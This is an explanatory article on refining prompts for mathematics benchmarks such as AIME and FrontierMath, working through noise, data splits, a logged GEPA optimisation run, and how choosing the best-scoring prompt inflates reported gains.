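# Refining prompts on hard reasoning benchmarks and the risk of overfitting them to the test

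## Benchmark scores, prompts and data splits

Prompt refinement means rewriting the text given to a language model alongside a problem so that the model solves more problems. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not change. Much of this work is done on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of problems with known answers. The procedure is mostly trial and error, with repeated rounds of running the model, reading its failures and changing the wording.

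The answers to benchmark problems are already known, so a score is useful as a forecast of how a model will do on new problems of the same kind. Revising a prompt against the same problems that later produce the reported score makes the forecast unreliable, because some of the revisions will help only on those problems. Prompt overfitting occurs when a prompt's advantage is larger on the problems used to tune it than on new, similar ones.

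### From a problem to a score

An item is one benchmark problem together with its reference answer. One item from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, concerns an isosceles trapezoid with parallel sides of length 500 and 650 and slanted sides of length 333. The bisectors of the angles at the ends of one slanted side meet at P, and those at the ends of the other meet at Q. The task is to find the length of PQ. The reference answer is 242, which is the average length of the parallel sides, 575, minus 333.

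The item appears in DSPy's *Tutorial* on AIME problems. DSPy is a software library for building programs out of calls to language models. The tutorial uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini as the solver, the model that answers the problems. The software joins each problem to the prompt, which is all the other text the model receives. The model then writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. A setting called temperature controls how often it departs from the most likely token. The tutorial sets temperature to 1, so a second run on the trapezoid problem can follow different steps and reach a different answer.

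DSPy then reads the model's answer from a dedicated field and tries to convert it to an integer. An item scores 1 if the integer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Text that can't be converted also scores 0, even a sentence such as "The answer is 242" when 242 is correct. Accuracy is the share of items that score 1.

Extraction rules vary between evaluations. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) used a common test program that takes the last number in the output as the answer, so some models lost marks for right answers in an unexpected format. When people extracted the answers by hand for a subset of the models, the main findings held. The researchers also raised the output limit from 256 to 1,000 tokens, because the default affected scores by cutting some models off before they had finished reasoning.

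### What a prompt contains

A prompt for mathematics can have an instruction, worked examples, a request for written reasoning and a description of the output format, though few prompts have all of these. The instruction in the DSPy tutorial is a single line, "Solve the problem and provide the answer in the correct format." The library adds a reasoning field before the answer field. The tutorial starts refinement from this seed prompt and measures any gain against it.

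*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a page from the research organisation Epoch AI about its benchmark of very hard problems, gives one of the longer prompts. The prompt has no worked examples. It includes a request to explain the reasoning before submitting, and it specifies an exact output format: a Python function named "answer" that takes no parameters, prints nothing and contains no comments. It also sets out how the model may run code and warns of a hard limit of 1,000,000 tokens, with a forced submission once the model passes 660,000. The rest is general advice, such as to begin with a high-level plan and to check the answer against the problem's requirements. A person could reword any of these lines to try to improve the score.

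For GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic, Zhang and colleagues followed the standard practice of putting five worked examples (solved problems) in the prompt before the real problem.

Chain-of-thought prompting means getting the model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google named the technique in 2022. The prompt can include example solutions that show their steps, or it can simply ask the model to reason step by step. This helps because each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next one, so the model can build on partial results it has written down. Developers now train many models to reason at length without being asked, so asking presumably helps those models less.

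### The benchmarks, easy and hard

GSM8K is the easiest of the mathematics benchmarks in common use. OpenAI released it in 2021, with about 8,500 word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In one, a man writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the solver must find how many pages he writes in a year. Zhang and colleagues report that the top models scored above 95% by June 2024.

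MATH-500 has 500 competition problems from MATH, a larger collection that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021. Its answers can be fractions or algebraic expressions, so the scoring program has to detect when two different strings are equivalent.

The AIME is harder and much smaller. Each year has two exams of 15 problems, and every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, which makes scoring easy. The best models have nevertheless saturated it. LLM Stats' aggregator page *AIME 2025* lists GPT-5.2 Pro at 100%. Old exams also carry a risk of contamination, meaning that their problems or answers were in the model's training data. *MathArena* (2025) avoids this by testing models on newly released competitions.

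What is still hard in late 2026? Not the original FrontierMath, whose problems can take a specialist hours or days. It has several hundred of them in four tiers, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. In early 2026 Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder, a trade publication, and Claude Fable 5 then reached 88%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement puts that model at 98%. (Both of these results are on a corrected version. In June 2026 Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems, so a wrong reference answer is no rare accident on benchmarks of this difficulty.)

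The hard benchmarks now consist of problems that no human had solved when the benchmark appeared. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 open problems associated with Paul Erdős. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. In the results of 1 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems (3%), and four other models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

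AI can do more with these problems than that 3% suggests. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, warn that the scores may substantially understate mathematical ability, since a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. For an earlier Erdős problem, an 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of Lean. With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved 5 of the 68 problems, a result Epoch AI reports separately from the scores. By 29 October, people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many through a single release of proofs by OpenAI. The best systems already do well on research problems with short known solutions. In a test that First Proof (2026) ran in October, the top system solved 9 of 10.

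The older benchmarks are still useful for studying prompts with weaker solvers. A better prompt cannot raise a score that is already 100%, but GPT-4.1 Mini scored 46.7% on AIME 2025 with the one-line seed prompt above.

### How far chance moves a score

Suppose that a solver, with a given prompt, has probability p of answering a randomly chosen item correctly. Each item contributes a 1 or a 0, with variance p(1 − p), and averaging over n independent items divides the variance by n. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and p, is the square root of the result:

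SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

At p = 0.5, where the standard error is largest, 30 items give √(0.25/30) = 0.091, or 9.1 percentage points. With 500 items, it is 2.2 points. Halving the error takes four times as many items. A measured score falls within two standard errors of the true accuracy about 95% of the time, so a solver whose true accuracy is 50% could score anywhere from 32% to 68% on one year's AIME by chance. On MATH-500, the same solver would usually score roughly between 46% and 54%.

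The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. It gives an error of zero for the four models that solved none of the 68 Erdős problems, as if the result were certain. By a common rule of thumb, no successes in n tries is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3/n, which is 4% here. So their 0% is not clearly different from GPT-6 Astra's 3%.

Small benchmarks are often run several times to reduce the noise in their scores. DSPy's tutorial runs the 30 problems of AIME 2025 five times and reports 70 correct out of 150. With n = 30, the formula gives a standard error of 9.1 points, which reflects chance in both which problems were on the exam and which tokens the model sampled. Repeated runs average out only the chance in sampling, so the 4.1 points that the formula gives for n = 150 is too low.

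Some algebra makes the difference plain. Let each item have its own probability of being solved. Write V for the variance of those probabilities across items, and W for the average, over items, of the variance from sampling. With k runs of n items,

SE = √( (V + W/k) / n )

A solver might always get 10 of the 30 problems right, always get another 10 wrong, and get the last 10 right half the time. Then V is 1/6 and W is 1/12. The standard error is 9.1 points for one run and 7.8 for five, and more runs cannot bring it below 7.5. The figure of 4.1 points would be right only if the solver had a 50% chance of getting each of the 30 problems right.

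Enough repeated runs will show which of two prompts does better on those exact 30 problems, because V drops out of that comparison. But that is rarely all we want to know. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) compares models on AIME exams from 1983 to 2025 and finds large differences between years, with most models doing substantially worse on 1994 and 2025. A hundred runs on the 2025 exam would measure performance on that exam very precisely, but wouldn't show how well the result holds for other years.

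Repeated runs are still worthwhile because random token sampling has a large effect on scores. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random draws. Scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points. (They report a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but independent draws on 30 items can't produce one above 9.1, so the top figure is probably closer to the gap between the best and worst runs.) They recommend averaging at least ten runs. Five may be too few, since *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* notes that even two sets of five runs can differ.

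Other settings affect scores about as much. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing only the temperature moved accuracy by up to 15 points, and that running the same model on a different computing cluster moved its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. To credit a gain to the prompt, researchers have to hold these settings fixed.

### Feedback, validation and test sets

The optimiser is the person, program or second model that proposes new prompts. It learns from failures on the feedback set, which is often called the training set in software and papers, although the solver's weights never change. The validation set consists of the items whose scores decide which candidate prompt is chosen. The reported score should come from the test set, whose items are used for neither purpose.

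GSM8K has separate training and test sets, and Zhang and colleagues took their five worked examples from the training set. The AIME has no such split, so people who tune on it must make their own. DSPy shuffles the 90 problems from 2022 to 2024 and puts 45 in the feedback set and 45 in the validation set. The 30 problems from 2025 are the test set.

The trapezoid problem is in the feedback set. If GPT-4.1 Mini gets it wrong, GEPA, an optimiser that has a second model rewrite the prompt, receives the answer 242 and a full written solution. The next prompt may well include a hint about trapezoids, and a correct answer to that problem would then be weak evidence of how well the model does geometry in general. Validation problems leak less because GEPA doesn't rewrite the prompt around them. But choosing the prompt with the highest validation score favours prompts that were lucky on those 45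 problems, which is called selection bias.

The rule is therefore to use the test set only once, after making every decision about the prompt. Someone who edits the prompt because of a disappointing test score and then tests again is using the test set as a validation set. A split's name doesn't reliably show how it is used. DSPy's own code, for example, passes the test items to a parameter called "devset", short for development set. The tutorial does score its seed prompt on AIME 2025 before tuning begins, as a baseline, which is harmless as long as the score doesn't influence the tuning.

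With the same model, the same seed prompt scored 37.8% on the validation set (17 out of 45) and 46.7% on AIME 2025. The AIME 2025 score was nine points higher even though that exam is harder for most models. With samples this small, chance is enough to explain the gap. If someone had edited the prompt between the two measurements, the edit would have appeared to improve it.

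## How a prompt for mathematical problems is refined step by step

Each round of refinement starts with the outputs that scored 0 on the feedback set. Programs can now run the whole loop, but people first developed it by hand.

### The loop by hand

Sorting the failures by cause takes the most judgement. Some are misreadings. Many AIME problems have a fraction m/n as their natural answer but ask for m + n, and a solver can stop at the fraction. Others are arithmetic slips or missed cases, such as forgetting the tilted rectangles when counting those in a regular 12-sided polygon. In the remaining failures, the mathematics may be correct, but the solver wrote "The answer is 242" where the scoring program required a bare integer, or ran out of tokens before reaching an answer.

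The right fix depends on what caused the error. A reminder to check what the problem requires may prevent misreadings, and a format rule often fixes format errors immediately. Arithmetic slips are harder to fix, because telling a model to be careful doesn't make it better at arithmetic. Cut-off outputs usually need a higher token limit rather than a reworded prompt.

A low score can come from the test setup rather than the prompt. In *Less Is More*, Cázares (2026) tuned prompts for true-or-false questions about algebra. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, Google's Gemma 4 31B got every "false" problem wrong and scored 50%. With the same prompt and a limit of 8,192 tokens, it scored 85%, though on only 20 problems. Someone who saw only the first score might have reworded the prompt unnecessarily. In another run, Cázares left out a setting in the test script, so the model received blank placeholders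 instead of the two equations. It scored 56%, which could be mistaken for the result of a poor prompt.

After the diagnosis, the prompt writer makes one edit, runs the prompt again on the same problems, and decides whether to keep the edit. The writer makes only one edit at a time because the effects of two simultaneous edits can cancel out, or the writer may attribute an improvement to the wrong edit.

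Deciding whether to keep an edit is hard because a few changed results can be due to chance. Suppose an edit fixes four problems and breaks one. If the edit had no real effect and each of the five changes was equally likely to be a fix or a break, four or more would still be fixes 19% of the time. Nine fixes and one break would be much better evidence, since a result at least that good happens by chance about 1% of the time. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove this variation. Cázares ran one prompt twice at temperature 0 on the same 69 problems and got 51 right the first time and 55 the second.

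### From worked examples to encouraging phrases

The first big gains from prompts in mathematics came from worked examples. In their 2022 work on chain-of-thought prompting, Wei and colleagues put eight problems with step-by-step solutions before each question, which raised the score of Google's largest PaLM model on GSM8K from 18% to 57%. Later that year, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues got much of the benefit without examples by adding the sentence "Let's think step by step", which raised the score of a version of GPT-3 on the same benchmark from 10% to 41%.

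People naturally wondered whether a different sentence would do better still. Yongchao Zhou and colleagues had a program search for one, and it found a longer sentence beginning "Let's work this out in a step by step way", which beat Kojima's by a couple of points on the GPT-3 model. The advantage did not carry over to other models. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, compared several phrases on GSM8K with PaLM 2-L, a later Google model:

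| Phrase added to the problem | GSM8K score |
|---|---|
| none | 34.0% |
| Zhou's longer sentence | 58.8% |
| "Let's think step by step." | 71.8% |
| "Break this down." | 79.9% |
| "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." | 80.2% |

Zhou's sentence is 13 points worse than Kojima's here. The last phrase became famous, and people joked about models that needed to breathe. But "Break this down" does practically as well in three words, so the breathing probably isn't what helps. (The two best phrases came out of an automated search, and Yang and colleagues list the ones with the highest test scores, so a little of their lead may be luck.)

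Rick Battle and Teja Gollapudi tested encouragement more systematically in 2024. They tried 60 combinations of openers such as "You are an expert mathematician", task descriptions, and closers such as "This will be fun!" on GSM8K problems with three open models, with and without a request for step-by-step reasoning. Encouragement helped in most cases, but no pattern held for all the models. Llama 2 70B without step-by-step reasoning did best with no system message. They used at most 100 problems, a sample size at which the standard error can reach 5 points, so the ranking of the 60 combinations is uncertain. Prompts from an automated optimiser generally did better than the handwritten ones, though some were very odd, and one of the best had the model act out a scene from *Star Trek*.

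### Forty prompts for one competition

Cázares's study is a detailed record of the manual loop on harder mathematics. It comes from a SAIR Foundation competition that Terence Tao announced in March 2026 in *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* (2026), a post on the blog What's new. The task in each problem is to decide whether one algebraic law for an operation on pairs of elements implies another. For example, "the order of the inputs doesn't matter" does not imply "the placing of brackets doesn't matter", because averaging two numbers satisfies the first law but breaks the second. A set with such an operation is called a magma. One magma that breaks an implication is enough to show that it is false, while showing that it is true requires a proof that covers every magma.

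Entrants in Stage 1 submitted a single text file of at most 10 kilobytes. The organisers' program inserted the two equations and sent the text to three fixed models, which had no tools.

Over five weeks Cázares tried more than 40 prompts, mainly on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The public problems come in four splits. The "normal" split has 1,000 problems, half of them true. The harder splits are hard1 (69 problems, 35% true), hard2 (200, half true) and hard3 (400, 49% true). Each problem cost a cent or less to run, so a full run on hard3 cost a few dollars at most.

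The table gives the main results, with the number of problems in brackets. AN3c, AN38 and AN45c are Cázares's labels for three of the prompts. The last column has scores from the organisers' own evaluation.

| Prompt | Bytes | hard1 | hard2 | hard3 | hard3, official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added advice | 0 | – | – | 59.8% (400) | 56.3% |
| AN3c | 4,306 | 78.3% (69) | 60.0% (50) | 64.0% (50) | – |
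| AN38 | 1,776 | 50.7% (69) | 51.5% (200) | 71.8% (400) | 65.3% |
| AN45c | 2,252 | – | – | 79.3% (400) | 55.5% |

AN3c shows how an unrepresentative feedback set misleads. Cázares developed it on hard1, where about two thirds of the answers are false, and gave it a rule that classified certain patterns as false outright. It scored 78.3% there, compared with the 65% it would have scored by answering "false" every time. On hard2, the same rule wrongly classified about half of the true problems as false.

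Many of the other edits also mostly changed which answer the model leaned towards. Without advice, gpt-oss-120b got 83% of the true problems and 38% of the false ones right on hard3. With one prompt that pushed it towards "false", it got 50% of the true problems and 88.5% of the false ones right. Cázares then merged two prompts with opposite strengths, hoping to get both, but the merged prompt scored near their average. Length didn't help either, and the longest prompt, at 4,878 bytes, scored lowest on hard3.

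Cázares chose most candidates on samples of 20 to 50 problems, which makes the plateau harder to interpret. The main list of results shows prompts tested on 50 problems from hard3 alongside a no-advice baseline of 59.75% on all 400, but the baseline scored 68% on the 50-problem sample. The best prompt on that sample, AN38, was only three problems ahead of the baseline, and about half of the others were behind it. The sample understated AN38's lead, which was 12 points on all 400 problems. Cázares concludes that a single prompt can score at most roughly 71% to 79% with this model. That may well be right, but only two of the 40-odd prompts have published scores on the full split.

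The reason for AN45c's success is also uncertain. Cázares credits the order of the instructions. AN45c first has the model check whether the first law forces a magma to have only one element, which would make any second law true, and only then look for counterexamples. AN38 reverses this order. But AN45c is also 476 bytes longer, so more than the order changed, and Cázares acknowledges that no controlled experiment has been done yet. As Cázares describes it, the check is whether a variable appears exactly once on one side of the equation. This check is faulty because the law x∗y = x passes it, yet holds on a set of any size if the operation always returns its first input.

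Then there are the official scores. AN38 kept a lead of 9 points over the official baseline, while AN45c fell from 79.3% to 55.5%, slightly below it. (Cázares gives the differences as +5.6 and −4.3, which come from subtracting the local baseline.)

A gain of nearly 20 points disappeared when the organisers ran the same prompt. Cázares blames a different mix of problems, but the official runs may have used the public problems. The study describes the official sample as 20 problems, and scores on 20 problems can only move in steps of 5 points. However, all 13 official hard3 scores in the study fit a total of 400 problems, and all 13 hard2 scores fit 200, which are the sizes of the public splits. If the official runs used the public problems, the drop must come from how the organisers ran the model. They used a different hosting company, a different random seed and twice the token limit. These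 differences don't fully explain the drop either, because Cázares's own 20-problem check with the official host scored 90% to 95%.

Other entrants tuned their prompts to particular splits more openly. One prompt scored 99.0% on hard2 and 56.3% on hard3. Another, which its maker named "hard3_overfitted", scored 51.0% on hard2 and 81.3% on hard3. Of the 13 entries with scores on both splits, only one was above 65% on each.

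*Birkhoff in 8.7 KB* describes a stricter approach by another entrant, Debtirtha Saha. The prompt lists nine magmas with a quick test for whether an equation holds in each. The model may answer "false" only if it can name one of the nine in which the first equation holds and the second fails. Otherwise it must answer "true". Saha found that most errors came from guessing at an equation's structure, so the prompt makes the model write out the relevant features before it applies any test. It also includes worked examples for the three magmas that caused the most trouble. This is a good use of the manual loop because each edit addresses a specific type of failure.

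Saha's reading of the final scores is less convincing. On the hardest problems, gpt-oss-120b scored 49.7% and the much smaller Gemma scored 65.8%. Saha suggests that Gemma followed the procedure faithfully while the larger model second-guessed it. The competition also published F1 scores, which combine how often a model's "true" answers are right with how many of the true problems it finds:

F1 = 2T / (2T + E)

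Here T is the share of all problems that are true and that the model answered correctly, and E is the share it got wrong. For gpt-oss-120b, E is 50.3% and F1 is 66.4%, which makes T 49.7%. This equals the model's overall accuracy, so it got no false problems right. A model that followed the prompt would do the same if none of the nine magmas refuted anything on the hardest set. Gemma's F1 on the normal problems was 13.3%, so it rarely answered "true" correctly. Saha proposes loosening the rule so that smaller models answer "false" more often, but Gemma would probably do worse with that change. Reading a few dozen of its outputs would have shown whether it was wrongly answering "true" or "false" more often.

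The plateau is a limit of prompting these models, since the problems are quite tractable. Cázares notes that the strongest model in the official tables got 90.2% on hard problems with no advice. Stage 2 of the competition allowed programs and required a proof or counterexample that Lean could check. *Rózsa* (Kissas, 2026) describes a solver that searches for both proofs and counterexamples. It got 199 of 200 problems right in that stage and came sixth.

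### Letting a model write the prompt

Five weeks is a long time to spend refining one prompt by hand. Automated optimisers run the same loop but use a language model instead of a person.

OPRO, the method that Yang and colleagues introduced, is the simpler of the two main designs:

1. The optimiser model receives a list of earlier prompts with their accuracy on a set of training problems, sorted from worst to best. It also receives a few sample problems and a request for a prompt that scores higher.
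2. It writes up to eight new prompts.
3. A program runs the solver with each new prompt on training problems and adds the prompts and their scores to the list.
4. The loop repeats until the scores stop improving or it reaches a set number of steps.

The optimiser is not shown failed solutions, so it has to infer from the scores which kinds of wording work. This suits short phrases like those in the table above. The optimiser's temperature controls how much new prompts differ from those that already score well. The method uses the same training scores to write new prompts and to choose the best one, with no separate validation set.

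GEPA brings back the step of reading failures. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, argue that a written record of what went wrong teaches an optimiser much more than a bare score does. Their algorithm works like this:

1. Split the problems into a feedback set and a validation set, and score the seed prompt on every validation problem. The seed is the first member of a pool of prompts.
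2. Pick a prompt from the pool.
3. Run the solver with it on a small random batch from the feedback set, and record its reasoning, its scores and any written comments from the scoring program.
4. Show all of this to the optimiser model and ask for a rewritten prompt.
5. Run the rewritten prompt on the same batch. If the score isn't higher, discard it.
6. If it is higher, score the new prompt on every validation problem and add it to the pool.
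7. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out. Then return the prompt with the highest average on the validation set.

Step 2 is the unusual part. A search that always revises the best prompt so far tends to get stuck, because every small change to that prompt may make it worse even when a very different prompt would be better. So GEPA notes which prompts score best on each validation problem and drops any prompt that another one matches or beats on every problem. It then picks at random among the rest, favouring prompts that are best on many problems. A prompt with a poor average can survive if it is the only one that solves some problem.

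The test in step 5 is very easy to pass because the batch is small and the optimiser has just revised the prompt in response to failures on the same problems. If the written comments include solutions, the new prompt can contain hints for the problems used to decide whether to keep it.

### One GEPA run from start to finish

DSPy's tutorial prints the complete log of a GEPA run. The solver is GPT-4.1 Mini and the optimiser is GPT-5, a stronger model. Each batch has three problems, and the feedback includes their answers and written solutions. The budget was about 560 attempts at problems, of which 450 were used for validation.

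In the first round, the solver got two of three problems right with the one-line seed prompt. The problems involved a number written in base 9, palindromes in two bases, and counting triples of numbers that add up to 300. GPT-5 then wrote a long prompt with a strategy for each problem and an instruction to put only the final value in the answer field, "e.g., 227, 585, 601". Those are the correct answers to the three problems. With the new prompt, the solver got all three right, and in validation it solved 19 of 45 problems, compared with 17 with the seed prompt.

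The second batch included the trapezoid problem with the answer 242. GPT-5's rewrite of the prompt contained a formula for that trapezoid and gave 242 as a sample answer. The solver still got only two of the three problems right, as it had with the previous prompt, so GEPA discarded the new prompt.

The run went on for 21 rounds and took about 100 minutes. In four rounds the solver got the whole batch right, which left nothing to fix. GPT-5 wrote 17 rewrites in the other rounds, and nine of them passed the batch test:

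| Round | Revised from | Batch score, before → after | Validation score (of 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | (seed prompt) | – | 17 |
| 1 | seed | 2 → 3 | 19 |
| 5 | round 1 | 0 → 1 | 24 |
| 7 | round 5 | 1 → 2 | 21 |
| 8 | round 5 | 1 → 3 | 19 |
| 9 | round 5 | 1 → 2 | 16 |
| 10 | round 7 | 1 → 3 | 18 |
| 12 | round 5 | 1 → 3 | 19 |
| 15 | round 7 | 1 → 3 | 21 |
| 18 | round 9 | 2 → 3 | 23 |

Every rewrite in the table did better than its parent on the batch, but on the validation set three did better, five did worse and one tied. Passing the batch test was therefore very weak evidence that a prompt had improved.

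GEPA accepted the winning prompt in round 5 because it solved one more problem than its parent in a batch of three. Four later revisions of it also passed the batch test, but all four scored lower on validation. Either the revisions made the prompt worse or its validation score of 24 was lucky. We can't tell which from the log, because GEPA scored each prompt only once on the validation set.

By the end, the ten prompts had together solved 36 of the 45 validation problems. At temperature 1, ten runs of the seed prompt would also have solved more problems together than any single run, so this total is only weak evidence that different prompts are good at different problems, the idea GEPA's selection rule relies on.

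### What the winning prompt contains

The seed prompt was 11 words long. The winning prompt has about a thousand words, and its content ranges from advice that would suit any competition to the solution of a single problem.

Under the general part of the prompt, the solver should identify the type of problem, respect limits such as the range of digits in a given base, and prefer structural arguments to trying every possibility. For a question about the greatest or least value, it should prove a bound and then give an example that reaches it. A good coach might give the same advice, and the format rules are equally general, although they still include the three leaked answers from round 1 as samples.

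The prompt then has six numbered sections on particular kinds of problem. Some of the content is widely useful mathematics, such as the fact that any two subsets of a five-element set must overlap if each has at least three elements. Other parts fit only one problem. One feedback problem asks for the number of ways to choose a and b so that the increasing sequence 3, 4, 5, a, b, 30, 40, 50 contains no four terms in arithmetic progression. The prompt states that a and b lie between 6 and 29, that 6 and 20 are impossible, and that the pairs (7, 9), (12, 21) and (16, 28) must be excluded. The solver would only have to count the 231 pairs formed by the remaining 22 values and subtract three to get the answer, 228.

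The sixth section goes all the way. It concerns 100 numbers in increasing order that add up to 0 and whose absolute values add up to 1, and it asks how far apart the 76th and the 16th can be. The prompt explains the method, carries it out and gives the result:

1/50 − (−1/32) = 41/800

The answer to the original problem is 41 + 800 = 841. The general method could help with a similar problem on another exam, but the value 41/800 almost certainly won't.

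GEPA is supposed to learn from the feedback set, so none of this is cheating. But the prompt contains both useful advice and memorised answers, and measuring how much each contributes requires testing the prompt on new problems.

### How much the gain is worth

The prompt's improvement on the validation set is weak evidence that it will generalise, because GEPA used scores on that set to decide which prompts to revise and then to choose this prompt over nine others. The DSPy tutorial cites the improvement as a reason to expect the prompt to generalise and calls the validation set "unseen", which is true only in the sense that GPT-5 never saw the problems.

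AIME 2025 is much better evidence, because its 30 problems were not used in the tuning. Over five runs, the seed prompt got 70 of 150 attempts right and the tuned prompt got 85, a rise of 10 percentage points to 56.7%. This is an average of three more correct answers per run of 30 problems.

A gain of three problems, or 10 points, is probably real on those 30 problems. Random sampling of tokens gives the difference between the two scores a standard error of at most 5.8 points. The standard error would be 3.3 points with the sampling variance of 1/12 from the earlier example of a solver with ten uncertain problems. In the likelier cases, the gain is between two and three times the standard error.

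For other exams, the uncertainty in the gain depends on how the prompt achieved it. Suppose the prompt turned three problems from always wrong to always right and changed nothing else. Then the gain per problem is 1 for three problems and 0 for 27, and the standard error from the choice of problems is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 30), or 5.5 points. If six problems instead went from always wrong to always right and three went the other way, the average gain is the same, but the standard error is 9.8 points, about as large as the gain. DSPy prints ten of the 150 attempts for each prompt. Among those, one went from wrong to right and two went from right to wrong, so the prompt didn't just add three solved problems to those the solver could already do.

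## How choosing the best prompt inflates its score

DSPy's winning prompt beat the seed prompt by 15.6 percentage points on the 45 validation problems and by 10 on AIME 2025. With so few problems, the difference of 5.6 points could easily be chance. But when a prompt is chosen because it had the highest validation score, we should expect its gain to shrink somewhat on new problems.

### What counts as overfitting

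Let Â(q) be the accuracy of prompt q on the items used to tune it, A(q) its average accuracy on new items of the same kind, and s the seed prompt. Then

overfitting of q = [Â(q) − Â(s)] − [A(q) − A(s)]

Nobody can observe A directly, so test-set accuracy has to stand in for it. For DSPy's prompt, the estimate is 15.6 − 10 = 5.6 points.

Measuring overfitting requires the seed prompt's scores as well as the winning prompt's. The seed prompt scored nine points higher on AIME 2025 than in validation, while the winning prompt rose only from 53.3% to 56.7%, so its lead over the seed prompt shrank. Comparing only the winning prompt's two scores would miss this overfitting. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) defines a prompt's inflation as its score on the selection items minus its accuracy on held-out ones. It defines the overstatement of a gain as the final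 prompt's inflation minus the starting prompt's, which is the overfitting defined above.

Contamination also inflates a benchmark score, but its cause is in the model's weights, so rewording the prompt won't remove it. It raises the seed prompt's score along with the tuned prompt's, so most of it cancels in the formula. Testing both prompts on new problems can help distinguish contamination from overfitting. If both scores drop by the same amount, the cause is contamination or harder problems. If the tuned prompt loses its lead, the likely cause is overfitting.

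Run-to-run noise lowers a score as often as it raises it, and averaging over repeated runs reduces it. It consistently inflates the reported score only when someone picks the highest of several noisy scores.

A prompt can also fail because the new problems differ in kind from those it was tuned on. *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "prompt distributional overfitting" and notes that such a prompt may still do well on held-out problems from the original source. For example, a prompt tuned for the AIME's integer answers could be useless on an exam that asks for proofs, even if it isn't overfitted in the sense used here.

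### Lucky prompts and leaked answers

A prompt can overfit by including material that helps only on particular items. For an object-counting task, Fu and colleagues contrast a broad rule, to list the items one by one before counting, with a narrow one, to count tomatoes as vegetables, not fruits. The value 41/800 in DSPy's winning prompt is narrower still. How much such material inflates the score depends entirely on what the optimiser writes. On a feedback set of 45 problems, each problem that the solver gets right only because of such a narrow hint adds 2.2 points to the score on that set and next to nothing to scores on other problems.

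The winning prompt's score tends to be too high even when no prompt contains anything specific to an item and the person choosing looks only at the scores, never at the problems. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the reason to keep development and evaluation data apart in prompt engineering is to stop the choice of prompt from biasing the final estimate, not to stop the model from learning the data.

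### The luckiest of twenty prompts

Suppose that k prompts are equally good, each with true accuracy p, and that we score each one on n items. Each score is p plus an error with standard deviation σ/√n, where σ = √(p(1 − p)). If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest score exceeds p on average by

(σ/√n) × m(k)

where m(k) is the expected maximum of k standard normal variables.

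There is no simple formula for m(k), but it can't exceed √(2 ln k). For any t > 0, the exponential of t times the maximum is at most the sum of the k separate exponentials, each of which averages e^(t²/2). Since the exponential function is convex, e^(t·m(k)) ≤ k·e^(t²/2), so m(k) ≤ (ln k)/t + t/2. The right side is smallest at t = √(2 ln k), where it equals √(2 ln k).

The table gives the results for p = 0.5.

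| Prompts tried | m(k) | √(2 ln k) | Excess on 30 items | Excess on 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 5.1 points | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 | 10.6 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 | 17.0 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 22.9 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 29.6 | 7.2 |

Choosing the best of 20 prompts on one year's AIME will make a solver that gets half the problems right appear to get about 67% right. On MATH-500 it will appear to get 54%. The first five prompts produce more than half the excess that 20 do, and going from 20 to 1,000 less than doubles it. People often use √(2 ln k) for m(k), but Hu and Tang note that the approximation is good only for large k. At k = 4 it gives 1.67, while the true value is 1.03.

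In practice, prompts aren't equally good, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. Suppose the true accuracies of 20 prompts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points, and noise adds errors with a standard deviation of 6 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 6²) = 6.7 points, and the best score is typically 12.5 points above the mean. In the model that Hu and Tang use, the real share of that lead equals the true accuracies' share of the variance, which is 9/45, or 20%. The winner is therefore only 2.5 points better than the average prompt.

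With 16 times as many items, the noise falls to 1.5 points. The winner's apparent lead shrinks to 6.3 points, but 5.0 of those are real. Adding items reduces the reported gain but increases the actual gain, so when prompt tuning seems to work unusually well on a small benchmark, noise may be inflating the result.

### Prompts scored on the same problems

The 17-point figure assumes that the scores are independent, as they would be if each prompt were tested on its own 30 problems. Normally all the prompts are tested on the same problems, so an easy set raises every score together. This shared luck averages out to zero and doesn't affect which prompt scores highest, so the inflation comes only from luck specific to each prompt.

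The best score can still be inflated when all 20 prompts are identical. The solver from the earlier example always gets 10 of 30 problems right, always gets another 10 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the last 10. If it runs the same prompt 20 times, the scores differ only because of random token sampling. Their standard deviation is 5.3 points, and the best of the 20 is about 10 points too high. Different wordings add some variation, so with 20 different prompts the excess for this solver would be between 10 and 17 points.

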